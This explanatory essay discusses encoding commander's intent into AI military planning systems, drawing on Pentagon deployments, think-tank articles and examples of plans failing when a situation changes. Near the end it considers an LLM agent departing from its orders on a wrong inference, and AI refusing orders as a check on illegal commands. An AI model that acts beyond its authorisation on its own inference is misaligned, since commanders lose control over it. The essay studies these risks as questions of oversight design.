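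In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, which monitors intelligence and operational systems and produces options for commanders within seconds. People still select the targets. In August the Pentagon added ChatGPT Mil to GenAI.mil, its general AI platform, partly for planning and logistics work. War on the Rocks' *The Machine Staff* describes both, along with a 2025 test at Nellis Air Force Base. In that test, an AI system produced courses of action in under a minute, and 97 percent were viable. Human planners took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of theirs were viable. However, the vendor had cleaned up the data beforehand, and an operator called the AI's output an "80 percent solution". A plan counted as viable if the available fuel and forces could support it, so a viable plan could still fail to serve the operation's purpose.

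*Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, published in War on the Rocks, reports that GenAI.mil gained 1.5 million users in six months. Most of them probably never plan an operation, so the figure shows how widely the forces have adopted AI, but not how often commanders give it their intent. Policy is still changing. In June 2026 a national security memorandum ordered a rewrite of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons so that these systems "respect the chain of command".

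### The case for encoding intent first

The usual safeguard is for a person to approve each use of lethal force. *Synthesized Command & Control* (Annett and Giordano, 2026), a Breaking Defense article from May, argues that this approval comes too late. By then, software may already have positioned the forces and ranked the targets. At Arden, for instance, a planner might move nearly every unit to the south bank by Friday noon and then ask the commander to approve an attack from there. The commander could refuse, but there would no longer be time to use the northern ford. Requiring approval at every step would avoid this, but it would sacrifice the speed that makes the software useful.

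*AI Enabled Decisions* (E-International Relations, 2022) similarly argues that a decision is the output of a whole process, and that people can lose control of it long before the final choice. Annett and Giordano therefore want software to take in the commander's intent, as constraints and weights, before it generates any options. The risk of losing control early is also the best argument for Myers's advice, which guides the planner's choices while it builds the plan, and the argument becomes stronger as operations speed up. In *Humanity's Last Order*, Lacey (2026) expects commander's intent to become decisive if AI pushes warfare beyond the speed of human thought.

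Annett and Giordano picture a system's behaviour as a spectrum, A(f). The low frequencies are things that change slowly, such as the commander's intent and policy, and the high frequencies are quick reactions to local events. A weighting function, W(f), strengthens or weakens each part, as an equaliser does with sound, to produce the system's actual behaviour, S(f).

The article describes an aim more than a method. It doesn't explain how to turn a paragraph of intent into W or how to measure the frequency of a decision such as whether to use the ford, and it reports no experiment. *A Framework for Adaptive Human-AI Teaming in Military Contexts* (Murray, Annett and Giordano, 2026) has since applied the idea to the Army's planning process by assigning roles to commanders, staffs and AI at each stage. *Losing the Loop*, another account of the proposal, from the National Defense University's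 Institute for National Strategic Studies (INSS), keeps some mandatory human checks, so encoding intent would supplement human approval instead of replacing it.

The philosopher Kate Devitt had proposed something similar in 2023, the advance control directive. She modelled it on the advance care directive, in which patients record their wishes about treatment in case they later can't express them. A commander would authorise certain actions for certain conditions before deploying an autonomous system. Such a directive suits operations that move too fast for people to follow, and very slow ones in which nobody could stay alert. The commander can take legal advice, think without time pressure and accept responsibility for a specific document. But an autonomous system that has lost contact with its commander has no one to interpret the directive when conditions don't quite match it, as doctors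 and relatives do for a patient.

### Choices hidden in an orderly plan

Denzel (2026), a Marine Corps planner, objects in *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not* that AI makes it easy to avoid the hardest part of planning. The LLMs Denzel used in campaign planning at U.S. Forces Japan produced tidy plans with balanced objectives and complete task lists. But a campaign can't pursue every objective fully, so the commander has to decide which ones will suffer. A balanced plan can hide that nobody has made that decision.

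Denzel's own headquarters had military, diplomatic and policy roles that didn't fit into one scheme. Each framework the LLMs produced was plausible, but each distorted a different role. The planners compared where the frameworks failed and recommended that the commander accept three separate roles, each with its own mission. He therefore sees AI as most useful for quickly producing several accounts of a problem, so the staff can find where the commander has to choose.

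Supporters of encoded intent could reply that setting weights makes a commander choose. Someone who makes an intact bridge worth three casualties has set an explicit priority. But people often don't know what a weight will make them give up until they see the plans. The museum visitor, for example, raised one penalty and got a plan without lunch. A commander who sets weights first and sees only one finished plan may never learn what they gave up. Denzel's method requires alternatives and time to study them, which a commander has months before a campaign but not during an air attack. His evidence is also one participant's account of one unusual headquarters, and a company with a single clear objective may have fewer hidden choices.

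### Judgement that officers stop practising

Encoding intent might weaken officers' moral judgment, even if it produced better plans. Ringquist and Thompson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases*, base this argument on Aristotle's view that people acquire practical wisdom by deliberating and acting. Officers who repeatedly defer to AI, especially under time pressure, may lose the ability to notice what matters morally in a situation. This could happen even if the AI's recommendations were more accurate and less biased than their own. Ringquist and Thompson don't want officers to reject AI, since ignoring a tool that improves decisions would also be imprudent.

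In *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) raise a similar worry about the ability to grasp a whole situation quickly, which Clausewitz considered essential to command. They add that when everyone uses the same models, a staff loses the variety of views that might reveal the models' mistakes.

These are arguments from philosophy and military theory, and neither article measures a decline in officers' judgement. AMBIPOM's users checked an LLM's work less as the session went on, which gives the arguments a little support. But that experiment measured attention during a single session and did not test how moral skill changes over a career.

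Writing a good statement of intent also takes judgement, so senior commanders would still get practice. Junior officers have more to lose, because the Army trains them by letting them work out how to carry out someone else's intent and by accepting their honest mistakes. If an automated planner fills in the details instead, these officers may reach senior command with little experience of the decisions they are supposed to encode.

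### When the situation departs from the model

A subordinate can use a commander's intent in situations the commander never imagined. Whether an automated planner can do the same with encoded intent depends on what has changed.

Suppose the enemy destroys the bridge at Arden. If an automated planner's goal is to get the convoys to their destination and its model includes the ford, it can reroute them, perhaps faster than an officer could. Encoded intent works well here because the modeller included the ford, even though the commander didn't expect to need it.

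Weights can fail even when every fact is in the model, because they record a commander's priorities but not the reasons for them. Suppose the planner's penalty is 10 for each casualty and 35 for damage to the bridge, so it will choose a plan with three extra casualties if that keeps the bridge intact. Then the river falls and the trucks can easily use the ford. The bridge now matters much less, but the penalty is still 35, so the planner will make the same choice. An officer who knew that the bridge was for the convoys would probably stop risking those casualties to protect it.

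The model doesn't represent some changes at all. If the people of Arden leave during the night, a planner with no variable for the population will keep producing plans to fight to bring food to an empty town, whereas an officer would stop and report.

An LLM could do better here because it can read the purpose in ordinary language, along with a report that the town is empty. *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* describes a military officer's hobby project in which AI agents look for underpriced computer hardware and follow his intent even when they can't reach him. He learned to convey his intent through repeated failures, and War on the Rocks offers this as evidence that agents can receive it. But buying hardware is a forgiving test. The MA-Bench results suggest that LLMs often miss what a commander would want them to infer. An LLM that departs from its orders because of a wrong inference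 could do more harm than a planner that stops.

Subordinates also sometimes refuse orders. Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, argues that armed forces are safer because officers and soldiers exercise independent judgement in a few circumstances, such as when an order is illegal. A system that carried out its commander's intent perfectly would remove this check. Torges suggests allowing refusals on narrow grounds such as legality, or requiring more than one person to commit the force, but expects commanders to resist these limits on their power.

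A planner could handle the first kind of failure better if it stored the reason for each weight and constraint, as O-Plan does for actions. It would link the penalty for damaging the bridge to the convoys' need for it. When the ford opened, the planner would flag the penalty and prompt the commander for a new one. It would also need an instruction to follow if it couldn't reach the commander, such as taking no further casualties for the bridge. Storing reasons wouldn't help with the empty town unless someone had thought to link the goal to the people living there.

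None of the systems described here has been tested directly for this ability. Pfaff (2026), in *Fighting with Data*, proposes judging command systems partly by how well they adapt to their environment, because past performance is a poor guide for probabilistic systems. Researchers could give officers and planners the same statement of intent, change the situation halfway through, and have experienced commanders judge the responses without knowing which came from planners. The planner's model should cover some of the changes but not others, and in a few cases the right response should be to keep to the original plan. *ADP 6-0* already supplies most of the criteria, which are whether the action furthers the intent, whether it is worth the risk of disrupting coordination with other units, and whether the subordinate reported it to the commander when able.
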